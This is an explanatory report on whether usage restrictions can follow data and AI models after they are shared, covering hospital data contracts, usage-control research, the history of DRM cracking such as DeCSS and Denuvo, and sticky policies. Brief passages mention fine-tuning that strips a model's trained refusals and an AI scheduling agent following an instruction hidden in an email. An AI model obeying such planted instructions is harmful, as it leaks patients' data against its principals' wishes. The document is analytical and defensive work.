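# Can Usage Restrictions Follow Data and AI Models After They Are Handed Over?

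## What does it mean for a restriction to follow a copy?

A usage restriction is a rule on what someone may do with information after receiving it. A research institute may share a dataset on condition that nobody resells it, and an AI company may release a model but forbid military use or the training of rival models. Such rules are hard to enforce because digital information is easy to copy perfectly, and whoever holds a copy largely decides what happens to it. Computer scientists have worked on this problem under the name "usage control" since the early 2000s, first for films, music and personal data, and now also for AI models and the data people feed into them.

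A hospital might send patient records to an outside company whose AI system books appointments, under an agreement that allows use "for scheduling only". Once the records are on the company's servers, an engineer there could train a new product on them, sell them to an insurer, or leave them on a forgotten backup disk. What holds the company to the agreement?

In the United States, the restrictions on such a company are mostly legal. *Business Associate Contracts* (2013), from the US health department (HHS), lists what a hospital's written agreement with the company must contain. The company may use the records only as the contract or the law permits. It must report any other use to the hospital, let the department inspect its books, bind its own subcontractors to the same terms and, when the contract ends, return or destroy the records "if feasible". A company that breaks the terms faces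 civil and sometimes criminal penalties. These duties are serious, but nearly all depend on the company's own conduct or apply only after someone has noticed a breach.

This point is at issue in a current lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reported in November 2026 that parents had sued over a tool that records and transcribes conversations with clinicians. They allege that the recordings went to the servers of the tool's vendor, Abridge, and that Abridge used them to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. The law on such training is unsettled. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in a New York State Bar Association journal, says that US health privacy law does not necessarily permit a vendor to train a commercial model on patient data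 without the patient's authorisation.

### Access control and usage control

Access control is the familiar kind of protection, such as a password, a staff role, or a list of people who may open a file. According to *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025), a conventional system applies its policy once, directly before use, so an administrator who lets someone read a file cannot control whether that person then distributes it.

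Usage control covers the time after the handover. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022) gives the example of a marketing company that may download household electricity data but must delete it within ten days. A full usage control system would check such conditions before, during and after use, and cut off access as soon as the company stopped meeting them.

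The two kinds of control also run in different places. In International Data Spaces, a design for data sharing between organisations, the provider typically runs the access checks and the recipient's side runs the usage controls (*Access and usage control*). This causes a problem because the hospital owns the computer that checks whether a record can be released, but the scheduling company owns the computer that would have to enforce "for scheduling only".

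Some usage rules are also harder for software to check than others. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) lists obligations such as storing data for no more than 30 days, not passing it on, and processing it only for an agreed purpose. Software can check the 30-day limit against a clock. A purpose limit like the hospital's is harder to check, because a program that reads a patient's record to find a free slot begins with the same operation on the same file as one that reads it to train a model.

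### Three problems with handing over information

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name that later writers use for the underlying difficulty. The paper defines "structured transparency" as an arrangement that enforces who can know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. It identifies three obstacles to such an arrangement.

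The **copy problem** is the root of the others. When someone shares information, the recipient gains control over its use and typically faces no technical limit on misuse, though a court or public opinion may still punish it. For example, a friend who receives a private photograph can forward it, and the sender can only get the friend to delete the copies that the friend remembers and admits to having.

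Hospitals have had the same experience with AI tools. In November 2026 the New York medical school Weill Cornell Medicine disclosed that individuals had put patients' imaging records into AI tools without permission and against its policy. Stempniak reported in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that the institution stopped the research, asked for the data to be deleted, and had found no sign of misuse. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool* (2026) describes a similar event in California, where a file of patient information went to an outside AI platform by mistake during an approved study. That hospital also asked for deletion. In both cases the available remedy was a request, which suggests how little control remains after a handover.

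Even a single machine usually holds several copies of the same data. The Technical University of Munich's *Overview* of its research on usage control gives the example of a picture downloaded from the web, which exists at once as network packets, part of a web page, pixels in memory and a file in the browser's cache. A rule that covers only the saved file leaves the other copies unrestricted.

The **bundling problem** is that people often cannot share one fact without sharing others. Trask and colleagues give the example of a driver's licence. A doorman needs to know only that a guest is old enough to enter, but the licence also shows the guest's name and address. Cutting out the date of birth and showing only that would not help, because the doorman trusts the date only as part of the whole card. Similarly, a scheduling service may need a line from a referral letter to judge how soon a patient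 must be seen, but the letter also contains the patient's history.

Appointing an inspector to address both problems leads to the **recursive oversight problem**. If the hospital hires an auditor to examine the scheduling company's servers, the auditor also sees the patient records and could misuse them, so the auditor needs oversight too.

Trask and colleagues are optimistic about bundling and oversight, where cryptographic methods can prove one fact without revealing the rest. But they hold that the copying problem "can never truly be solved", and arguably should not be. The provider can sometimes avoid the handover. For example, a hospital can calculate the mean weight of newborns for a researcher and send only the figure, keeping the only copy of the records. This works only if someone knows in advance which question needs an answer.

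### Prevented, detectable and promised

The same contract clause can have very different force depending on the technology around it. A restriction counts as *prevented* when the recipient cannot carry out the forbidden use. It counts as *detectable* when the recipient can carry out that use but leaves evidence that the provider has a real chance of finding. It counts as only *promised* when nothing but a contract or a norm backs it.

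Pretschner and colleagues made nearly the same distinctions in 2006, using the terms controllable, observable and trusted. They compare the middle case to a red traffic light. The police cannot stop a driver from crossing it, but with a camera at the junction they can send a fine. Hilty, Pretschner and Basin built a monitor of this kind for data. One part runs on the provider's side and decides whether the recipient has broken a rule. The other runs on the recipient's side and sends signals about what happens there. This second part is the weak point because, unlike a traffic camera, it is in the hands of the party being monitored, and a dishonest recipient has a motive to block its signals.

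When a provider can neither prevent nor observe a breach, Pretschner and colleagues propose weakening the rule until it becomes observable, as long as any breach of the weaker rule is also a breach of the original. Their example is deletion. A hospital can hardly confirm that a company has erased every record, but it may be able to confirm that the company ran the delete commands. If the commands never ran, the company has certainly broken its duty, but even if they did, a second copy may still exist. The weaker rule therefore gives no false alarms but can miss real breaches, and a provider who forgets this will mistake a record of the commands for proof of deletion.

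Applied to the hospital's agreement, the scheme gives a mixed picture:

| Rule for the scheduling company | Strength | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No use of home addresses, which the hospital removes before sending | Prevented | The company has no addresses to misuse |
| No sale of contact details | Detectable | The hospital can add a few invented patients and watch who rings their numbers |
| Deletion when the contract ends | Partly detectable | Logs can show a delete command, but not the absence of other copies |
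| No training of other products | Promised | Training happens inside the company, out of the hospital's sight |

The only rule in the first category is strong because of what the hospital did not send. The rule most likely to matter to an AI company is in the last category.

Prevention has its own drawbacks, though it sounds like the best of the three. The Munich group tried blocking forbidden actions inside ordinary software and found that programs crashed when they were refused an action their developers had assumed would work. Users also dislike being blocked and tend to look for workarounds. The group therefore shifted its effort to detection. *Usage Control in Service-Oriented Architectures* (Pretschner, Massacci and Hilty) also favours observation in many cases, for the more basic reason that a customer of an online service has no control over the service's machines.

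Detecting a violation helps enforce a restriction only if someone reads the evidence, traces it to a particular recipient and can penalize that recipient. If any of these is missing, the restriction in practice depends on the recipient keeping a promise.

### Who or what is "untrusted"?

Security engineers often say that data is going to an "untrusted" party. The word covers three different worries.

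One possibility is that the scheduling company itself wants to break its terms because patient data is valuable to it. Encrypting the records on their way to the company doesn't prevent this, since the company is meant to read them. The hospital can rely on penalties and audits, choose a different company, or keep the records on its own systems.

A second worry is that even if the company is honest, it may run its software on rented servers, where an intruder or a technician at the cloud provider could read the records. A contract with the company does little to stop either of them. Encryption helps, as do trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are sealed areas of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner.

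The third is about the AI system. Here the company is honest and its servers are secure, but the scheduling software puts a diagnosis into a message to the wrong person, or follows an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email. A contract can't bind a model, and sealed hardware would keep the computation secret without preventing the mistake. The useful remedies are limits on what the system can read and where it can send information.

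It also matters whether a restriction is meant to stop deliberate misuse or carelessness. The upload at Loma Linda was an accident. Pretschner and colleagues expected usage control to work first in places such as banks and public administrations, partly because some of the people there would break rules by mistake. Software that blocks copying may still stop someone who is tired from pasting records into the wrong window, even if a determined engineer could remove the block in an afternoon.

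### Models, weights and keys

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called **weights**. Setting these numbers through training is very expensive, but anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Copying the weights copies the model, so the copy problem applies to an AI system much as it does to a patient record.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, usually at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A clinic might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports to make it better at writing them. The same procedure can remove restrictions the developer trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests.

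A **hosted model** stays on its provider's servers. Customers send requests, usually through an API (a way for one program to call another), and receive answers. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) observe in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that this lets the owner enforce rules on use and withdraw access later. In effect, hosting turns usage control back into access control, because the provider can decide whether to answer each request.

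An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

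**Encryption** scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. It protects records well on a stolen disk or a tapped line. Ordinary encryption does not by itself restrict what a recipient does with the data, because the recipient needs either the key or the unscrambled data to do any work.

### Four handovers

Four situations in which AI changes hands, or data passes to AI, raise these questions in different forms.

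In the first, a person or organisation gives **data to an agent**, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as files, email and the web. The hospital's scheduling service could be one. It needs the patient's details to arrange a visit, but the email tool it uses to confirm the appointment can also send those details elsewhere. The provider has to worry about the company, its machines and the AI system.

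In the second case, a company sells **answers from a hosted model**. The weights stay on its servers, but the customer keeps the text. Training a competing model on these answers is known as distillation, and many providers forbid it. The provider sees every request and can refuse new ones, but it cannot take back answers it has already sent.

The third is the release of **weights that anyone can download**. The developer gives the whole model to unknown recipients. Tse and colleagues note that developers can then no longer monitor how people use the model or trace a particular misuse to its source. Some licences keep the developer's right to sue, but Bluemke and colleagues point out that a licence does not prevent the misuse and that the developer may never learn of it.

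The last is **a model installed inside a customer's own network**. Banks, hospitals and armed forces want this when their data must not leave the premises. This protects the customer's data but exposes the vendor's weights, which now sit on hardware the customer owns. The vendor at least knows who the customer is and has a signed contract. It can also encrypt the weights, but the customer's machine must decrypt them to run the model. Film studios had the same problem when they sold encrypted discs to people who owned the players. They responded with digital rights management (DRM), technology that tries to make the recipient's device enforce the provider's limits.

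## Why did copy protection on films, music and software mostly fail?

Encryption usually protects two parties who trust each other from a third. When a shopper sends a card number to an online store, both want it kept secret, and an eavesdropper has no key. Copy protection uses encryption for a harder task, because a film studio wants its customers to watch a film but not copy it. Cory Doctorow, then at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (2004) that encryption cannot do this job because in digital rights management (DRM) "the attacker is also the recipient".

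A scrambled disc is worthless to a customer unless it plays at home, so the customer has to be given the scrambled film, a player that contains the unscrambling method, and the key. Encryption only protects against people who lack the key, so a longer key or a better cipher doesn't help. The studio can only hide the key inside the player and hope that no owner finds it, though every owner can take the player apart in private for as long as they like.

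Doctorow gave a follow-up talk to researchers at HP in 2005. In an extract on his website, Craphound, he objects in principle to machines that obey a film studio or record company over their owner. He argues that an outsider who can overrule a computer's owner can also use the computer to spy on the owner.

The argument about the key shows that a determined owner can in principle always get at it, but not how long that takes. Doctorow told his audience that people break DRM systems in minutes or days, and rarely months. That was an overstatement, because the protection on DVDs lasted almost three years.

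### The DVD scrambling system

Film studios protected DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), CSS was meant to ensure that only players with licensed technology could decrypt and play a film, and that those players could not copy it.

The system depended on keeping secret both the scrambling method, which manufacturers learned only after signing a licence, and the player keys, which they built into their machines and software. Each disc had its own key and carried many locked copies of it, one for each player key, so that every licensed player could open one. If one manufacturer's player key became public, the studios could leave out the copy it opened from future discs. But that would also have stopped new films from playing for honest customers who had bought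 that brand, and it would not have protected the discs already sold.

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two others worked out both secrets. According to The IT Law Wiki, they did it by reverse-engineering a licensed DVD player. The player already contained what they needed, so they did not have to break the encryption from outside, as an eavesdropper would. Doctorow's account treats the scrambling method as common knowledge, which it was by 2004, but before the break the studios had also relied on its secrecy.

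The three then wrote a program, DeCSS, that turned a protected disc into an ordinary video file, so anyone who had the program could do this without their skill. The code spread across websites and newsgroups, and people printed it on T-shirts. Within weeks other programmers showed that the cipher was weak enough to let them calculate more player keys, so withdrawing a single key would no longer have helped.

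The DVD business did very well even after CSS was broken. *Content and Control* (Slater, Smith and colleagues, 2005), a Harvard study of online music and film, cites a trade report that spending on DVDs rose by 40% in 2003, four years after the break. Most buyers did not want to copy discs, and a film was still a large file to download. CSS no longer stopped individuals from copying discs on a computer, but it still constrained manufacturers, which had to accept the studios' conditions to get a licence. These included region codes, which stop a disc bought in France from playing on an American machine.

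### The darknet paper

Four Microsoft engineers drew the general lesson in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital content without permission, from file-sharing networks to discs and passwords passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden websites.) They made three assumptions:

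1. Some users will obtain any widely distributed item in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy an item if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

The first assumption covers more than broken encryption. A film can leak from the studio before it has copy protection, or a viewer can record it as it plays, a route known as the analog hole. Ordinary sharing is then enough to spread it widely. If everyone who has a copy gives it to one new person each day, a single leaked copy becomes more than a million in 20 days.

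Biddle and his co-authors concluded that lawsuits might slow file-sharing networks but would not end them, and that no protection system could keep popular content out of them. A protection system's success therefore depends less on how hard it is to break than on how easily people can share copies. If copies could reach everyone instantly, even a sophisticated system would be useless. If people could share only within small, isolated groups, even a poor system would work well, because each group would have to break it again.

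They also introduced a test for protection systems, which they called "break-once, break everywhere". A system fails if the knowledge gained from breaking one device is enough to break all the others, and their example of a failure was CSS. A system passes if each device needs a fresh attack. Passing still offers limited protection, because if one expert spends a month breaking a single player and extracts a clean copy of the film, everyone else can download that copy without breaking their own players. Requiring a fresh attack on each device helps much more when the provider keeps sending new content or new keys, since an earlier leak then does not unlock later broadcasts.

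The paper is persuasive partly because its authors worked for a company that sold DRM, though they wrote that the opinions were their own. But it is mostly reasoning and prediction. Biddle and colleagues admitted that existing systems were a poor guide to how well DRM keeps content off these networks, because most of the content protected until then was of little interest or was also sold unprotected. They also limited their claim to goods that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. This limit matters for data and AI models because a provider may hand them to a dozen known customers.

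### The arithmetic of break once, run everywhere

The more people who try to break a protection, the more likely it is that at least one will succeed. If each recipient has a chance *p* of breaking it, each has a chance 1 − *p* of failing. If *n* recipients try independently, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a protection is so good that each recipient has only a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it. With 5 million recipients, the chance that they all fail is 0.999999^5,000,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. With 20 recipients, the chance that someone breaks the same protection is 0.002%.

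| Recipients | Chance of a break if each has one chance in a million | Chance of a break if each has one chance in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Better engineering can't easily offset the risk of selling to a mass market. To bring the risk that any of 5 million recipients breaks the protection down to 1%, designers would have to make it 500 times harder to break, cutting each person's chance from one in a million to about one in 500 million.

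Real recipients are neither independent nor equally able. Crackers share their findings, and the people who try hardest are usually the most likely to succeed, so the mass-market figures, if anything, understate the chance that someone breaks the protection. The figure for 20 recipients can also be too low, because a one-in-a-million chance may be reasonable for someone who bought a film for the evening, but not for a rival company with an engineering team and a strong motive. If each of 20 such companies had a 5% chance, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded.

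The formula also covers only the first break. The harm from that break depends on whether the result spreads, and a company that has quietly extracted a valuable secret may prefer to keep it to itself.

### What happened to later schemes

The industry learned from the DVD and gave Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD a new encryption system, with a stronger cipher and a better way of withdrawing leaked keys. But from late 2006, hobbyists extracted keys from the software players on ordinary computers. The licensing body withdrew those keys, and hobbyists found others. In 2007 the body's lawyers asked websites to take down one key, a string of 32 characters, but so many users of the news site Digg reposted it that the site stopped deleting it.

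Another system, HDCP, scrambles the signal on the cable between a player and a screen. In its first version, all device keys came from a single master key. In September 2010 someone published the master key, and Intel, which had developed the system, confirmed it was real. Anyone with the master key can produce new working device keys, so withdrawing individual keys became pointless.

Sony BMG tried to protect music CDs in 2005 with software that installed itself when a customer played the disc on a Windows computer. The programmer Mark Russinovich discovered that one version hid itself the way malicious software does, and virus writers soon used the software to hide their own programs. The company recalled the discs and settled lawsuits. The protection harmed paying customers but not people who downloaded illegal copies.

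By then the case for protecting music was weak. Biddle's group had predicted that a shop would probably earn more from unprotected songs than from protected ones, because a protected song costs money and is less useful than the free copy. Apple began selling part of its catalogue without DRM in 2007, Amazon opened a DRM-free music store the same year, and in January 2009 Apple announced that it would drop DRM from all the music it sold. Lock-in was another reason besides piracy. Slater and colleagues had noted that DRM can lock out rival makers of players, and record companies had come to dislike how firmly Apple's DRM tied their customers to Apple.

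### What anti-circumvention law added

Where technical locks were weak, the industry asked for a law against breaking them. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making or distributing tools for breaking such locks or locks that prevent copying. The law has some exceptions, but the usual defences to copyright infringement, such as fair use, do not apply. The law firm Holland & Knight (2002) put the maximum criminal penalty for a repeat offence at $1 million or ten years in prison.

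The studios sued websites that offered DeCSS and won. In August 2000 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that posting the program broke the law, and the ruling also covered links to other sites that offered it. An appeals court agreed in 2001, but the program stayed in circulation. Norwegian courts tried Johansen and acquitted him.

The law works best against businesses. A company that sells a DVD copier has money and a brand to lose, so section 1201 keeps such products out of ordinary shops. Suing the public was much less practical. Slater's team reported that more than 60 million Americans had used file-sharing networks and that the music industry had sued 6,952 people for sharing by November 2004, or about one in 8,600 users. Some surveys suggested that the first lawsuits reduced file sharing, but measurements of internet traffic showed it still growing.

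Anti-circumvention law also had drawbacks that its supporters had not mentioned. Researchers usually find weaknesses in a security system by publishing attacks on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* recounts how Edward Felten, a university professor who had defeated a protection for digital music, was threatened with legal liability if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges. Doctorow complained that the law lets companies write their own rules. Copyright gives no one the right to decide in which country a customer may watch a disc, but a customer who bypasses a region code to watch a French disc in America can still break the law.

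### Delay as the goal

Doctorow argued that DRM doesn't keep ordinary people from getting copies, because they can search for one that an expert has already released. He was answering defenders of DRM, who often concede that experts will break it but say that it only has to stop ordinary people, like a speed bump. He described a mother who tried to record her children's *Toy Story* DVD onto tape so that sticky fingers would ruin the tape and not the disc. The copy protection stopped her, and he thought she was likely to conclude that she should download the next film.

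Copy protection does little once a clean copy is online, but it can still help by delaying the first copy. That delay is valuable for some products, such as PC games, which earn much of their money soon after release. Denuvo, an Austrian company, sells software that makes games hard to alter or copy, and publishers use it to protect those early sales. McNally (2026) explains in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* that publishers pay for the software by subscription and that many quietly remove it after a few months.

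In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Entertainment Computing*, University of North Carolina researcher William Volckmann estimated how much revenue a game gains from the time before its copy protection is cracked. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he examined 86 games with Denuvo that came out on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Crackers broke the protection on some games within days, on others after months, and never on the rest. Volckmann treated this timing as largely a matter of chance and compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games that were still protected. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he used the numbers of user reviews and players instead.

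Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, while a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. After twelve weeks, so little revenue was left that a crack made almost no difference. For a game that would otherwise earn $10 million, staying uncracked for six weeks instead of a few days would be worth about $1.5 million. Slashdot puts the average loss at 19%, while heise's *Games* reports a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

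The study's design depends on the timing of cracks being close to random. Volckmann found that expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked sooner than others, which supports this assumption. But crackers may still target the games with the most excited audiences first, and sales of those games may also fade differently. Because every game in the sample had Denuvo at first, the study measures the damage from a crack but not how many customers refuse to buy a game because it contains DRM. Even so, it is the best evidence that imperfect protection can pay for itself, and it supports removing the protection after about three months.

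### Denuvo in 2026

Volckmann's data end in 2022, and crackers have since become much faster. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) describes a bypass from late 2025 that runs deep in the operating system and answers Denuvo's checks for the game. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that such bypasses let pirates play new games on the day of release. But users must first switch off some of Windows' security features, and many are unwilling to do that for an anonymous hacker's software.

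A cracker known as voices38 offers a safer alternative by removing the checks from the game itself, which takes longer. InternetUA's *Система Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) counted six games cracked within a single day in September 2026, but most were years old. The newer game *Pragmata* took voices38 about a month to crack. By Volckmann's figures, a month covers much of the period in which a crack is expensive for publishers, so Denuvo may still be worth something to them, at least for customers who won't risk the day-one bypass.

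Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 in California in September 2026 for allegedly breaking its protection on 26 games. Denuvo owns no copyright in the games, but the DMCA lets anyone harmed by circumvention sue. It did not know who voices38 was, so the court let it demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company behind Steam. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Denuvo told the court in November it still had no name. Discord's record was blank apart from a deleted username, and Reddit refused to hand anything over. Valve produced seven accounts, each with a different email address, and payment or login data from countries including Germany, Brazil and Kazakhstan. Denuvo asked for another 90 days, and new cracks have continued to appear.

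Legal pressure did have some effect elsewhere. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a group known for the operating-system bypasses shut down after a member cited legal action as a concern. A lawsuit can evidently frighten people it has not named, but it does not restore protection to the games the group had already cracked.

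### Where copy protection has worked

Game consoles have one of the better records. The manufacturer designs the whole machine, which runs only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The manufacturer can also send out repairs over the internet and bar altered consoles from online play. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006, and it was not until the end of 2010 that researchers showed how a mistake in Sony's signatures let them calculate the secret signing key. Repairs sent over the internet can't fix every flaw. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's start-up code, which is fixed in the chip, so Nintendo could correct it only in consoles it had yet to build.

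Regular contact with the provider also helps protect satellite and cable television. Broadcasters change their encryption keys every few seconds, so a leaked key becomes useless almost at once unless someone can pass on each new key very quickly. Biddle and his co-authors add that a provider's losses grow with the number of customers who share a key, so a cable company that can send different signals to small groups is safer than a satellite company that sends one signal to millions. Online games have stronger protection still, because part of the game runs on the publisher's servers and never reaches the player's computer. A hosted AI model is protected in the same way.

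Enforcement is also easier when a seller has few customers and knows who they are. Companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks, which is why Biddle's group thought goods sold to businesses were at less risk than those sold to the public. Expensive professional software can therefore survive with weak locks, which remind honest firms to pay for each additional user, while the threat of an audit discourages deliberate underpayment.

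Film and music streaming depends on low prices and convenience. Encryption doesn't keep popular series off pirate sites, where they still appear within hours of release, but it does let a service stop downloaded songs and films from playing in its app when the customer stops paying. Most people accept this because the legal service is cheap and easy, and few subscribers will spend an evening looking for a pirated copy. Slater's team wrote in 2005 that online shops would have to "compete with free" by being more convenient and reliable than file-sharing networks.

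Weak copy protection can also serve a provider well if the content soon loses its value. A football broadcast is worth little the day after the match, and a PC game makes most of its money within twelve weeks. A patient's diagnosis stays sensitive for life, so protecting it for only twelve weeks would be almost useless.

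## Can usage rules be attached to data and enforced after it is shared?

Copy protection usually enforces one rule, that customers may play a film or song but not copy it. Someone who shares sensitive data often needs more detailed rules. A hospital might tell a billing company to read each record at most five times, use it only for billing, and delete it after 30 days. Since the early 2000s, researchers have worked on writing such rules in a form that software can read and on keeping them attached to the data when it is shared. They have largely succeeded at both, but enforcing the rules on the recipient's computer has been much harder.

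### Writing the rule for a computer

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed a model called UCON, in which the system makes a new decision each time someone tries to use the data. The decision can depend on three kinds of test. Authorizations compare facts about the user and the data, such as a clerk's role and a file's security label. Obligations are things someone must do before or during use, such as accepting a licence agreement. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or the device's location.

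UCON also lets the system keep checking during use, and lets the use change the facts it checks. Park and Sandhu give the example of a file that ten people may use at once. An eleventh person can open it, but the system then cuts off whoever started first. With prepaid access, the system opens an e-book only if the reader's credit covers the price, and deducts the price from the credit.

Suppose the hospital sends a record on 1 January. In UCON's notation, with s for the user and o for the record, most of its rule fits into two lines:

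allowed(s, o, read) ⇒ reads(o) < 5 and purpose(s) = billing and today ≤ 31 January

stopped(s, o, read) ⇐ today > 31 January

The system adds one to reads(o) before each reading, so a sixth attempt fails. If a clerk still has the record open when the deadline passes, the second line closes it. The arrow in the first line makes the three tests necessary but not sufficient, so the hospital can add more.

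UCON doesn't cover the duty to delete, because it evaluates its tests when someone asks to use the data, and a deletion falls due even if nobody is asking. Park and Sandhu deliberately left duties that arise without a request out of their core model. After 31 January the system would refuse to open the record, but the file would still be on the disk.

The two lines also depend on someone supplying facts honestly. If the counter sits on the billing company's computer, an administrator there can reset it to zero. Park and Sandhu noted that rules on a recipient's machine need a trusted monitor there, and they left its design to others.

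### Binding the rule to the data

A **sticky policy** is a set of machine-readable rules that travels with the data. The simplest version is a label in the file, which anyone can delete. Pearson and Casassa Mont, in *Sticky Policies*, described a stronger version that uses encryption and an independent "trust authority", which might be a consumer organisation or a certification company. Applied to the hospital, it works like this:

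1. The hospital writes the policy, generates a random key and encrypts the record with it.
2. It joins the key to a hash of the policy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It encrypts this pair so that only the trust authority can open it, signs the result, and sends everything to the billing company.
3. The company forwards the policy and the locked key to the authority, but not the record.
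4. The authority checks that the policy is genuine and that the company satisfies it. It may demand a signed promise to comply, consult a blacklist, or test what software the company runs.
5. If the checks succeed, the authority sends the company the key and logs the promise and the release. The company decrypts the record.

The protection is strong until the authority releases the key. The company holds only scrambled data, and it can't swap in a more lenient policy because the fingerprint would no longer match.

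Once the company has decrypted the record, whether it follows the rules depends on its software and its honesty. Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledged that after decryption "the binding is broken". The authority could try to enforce the five-reading limit by releasing the key separately for each reading, but the company could keep the key or the readable text after the first.

The log can still be useful in court. If the record turns up at an insurer, the hospital can use the log to show that the company received the key on a certain date and promised not to pass the record on. But if several companies received the record, the log doesn't show who leaked it. Pearson and Casassa Mont also suggested splitting the key among several authorities so that, for example, any three of five must agree to release it. This guards against a corrupt or unreachable authority, but a dishonest recipient who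 passes the checks still gets the record.

### What can a provider control, and what can it only observe?

The distinction that Pretschner and colleagues draw between rules a provider can control and rules it can only observe helps to show where sticky policies stop working. They stress that control exists only with respect to a particular set of mechanisms, so the same rule can be controllable on one machine and a bare promise on another:

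| Rule | On a machine whose software the provider can trust | On a machine the recipient fully controls |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after 30 days | Controllable, for every copy the software tracks | A report of the delete command is observable, if the recipient sends it honestly; the absence of other copies is a promise |
| Do not forward | Controllable, for every channel the software watches | Observable if a leaked copy surfaces and carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient |
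| Use only for billing | Only a substitute is controllable, such as "open only in the billing program" | A promise |

Where the software is trustworthy, it can do more than block an action. In *Mechanisms for Usage Control*, Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues (2008) described mechanisms that delay an action, alter it or trigger another one. For example, a player might reduce the sound quality of a song that the listener has not paid for, and an "eraser" might delete a file a set number of days after it arrives. But their model assumes that the recipient keeps the data in a secure store and that everything leaving the store passes through these mechanisms. They noted that someone could still photograph the screen.

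*Data Usage Control Enforcement in Distributed Systems* (Kelbert and Pretschner, 2013) describes a working version for the operating system OpenBSD. It tracks a protected file as programs read it and send it over the network. When the data reaches another computer, the policy goes with it and the software there enforces it. Relative to the normal transfer time, the delay was modest for large files and considerable for small ones. Sending 100 kilobytes by FTP, a file transfer protocol, took 0.215 seconds instead of 0.017 in the best case. A web transfer of 128 megabytes took 14.4 seconds instead of 11.5, though in the worst case it took 65.

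The prototype protects against ordinary users, such as an employee who tries to send a business report outside the finance department, but not against the owner of the machine. Kelbert and Pretschner wrote that a user with full administrator rights could easily switch the system off, and that a malicious recipient could install fake components that appear to enforce the policy. They suggested certificates, which would help to hold someone liable for the deception but would not prevent it.

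### Why is purpose the hardest rule to check?

A purpose is a person's reason for doing something, but the computer records only what the person did. The reason may also change after the computer has checked it. A clerk might export a list of unpaid bills in the morning to send reminders, and a colleague might use the same list that afternoon to pick targets for expensive loans. Software that labels the list and tracks it across files could show where it went, but not why the colleague opened it.

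People also disagree about what a purpose includes, such as whether "billing" covers searching for fraudulent claims or training a model to predict which patients will pay late. Two lawyers could reasonably give different answers, so a programmer can't resolve the disagreement by writing a better test. Pretschner and colleagues assumed that a separate vocabulary would define the permitted purposes, and they listed the problem as unsolved.

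In practice, systems check something that usually indicates the user's purpose, such as their department or the program that opens the file. This keeps a marketing employee out of the billing records but does little to stop a billing clerk from using the billing program to look up a neighbour. A system can also make users declare a purpose before they see the data. They can still lie, but the false statement stays on record.

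### Document protection inside companies

The oldest commercial use of these ideas is enterprise rights management, which companies use to control confidential documents after sending them out. Scalavino, Gowadia and Lupu (2009), in *PAES*, treated Microsoft's Rights Management System as typical. An author registers a document with a server, which produces a licence containing the list of permitted readers and the locked key. A reader's software sends this licence to the server and receives a second one with that reader's rights and a usable key. The software is supposed to enforce rules such as "view but do not print". This is close to the sticky-policy protocol, with the company's own server as the trust authority.

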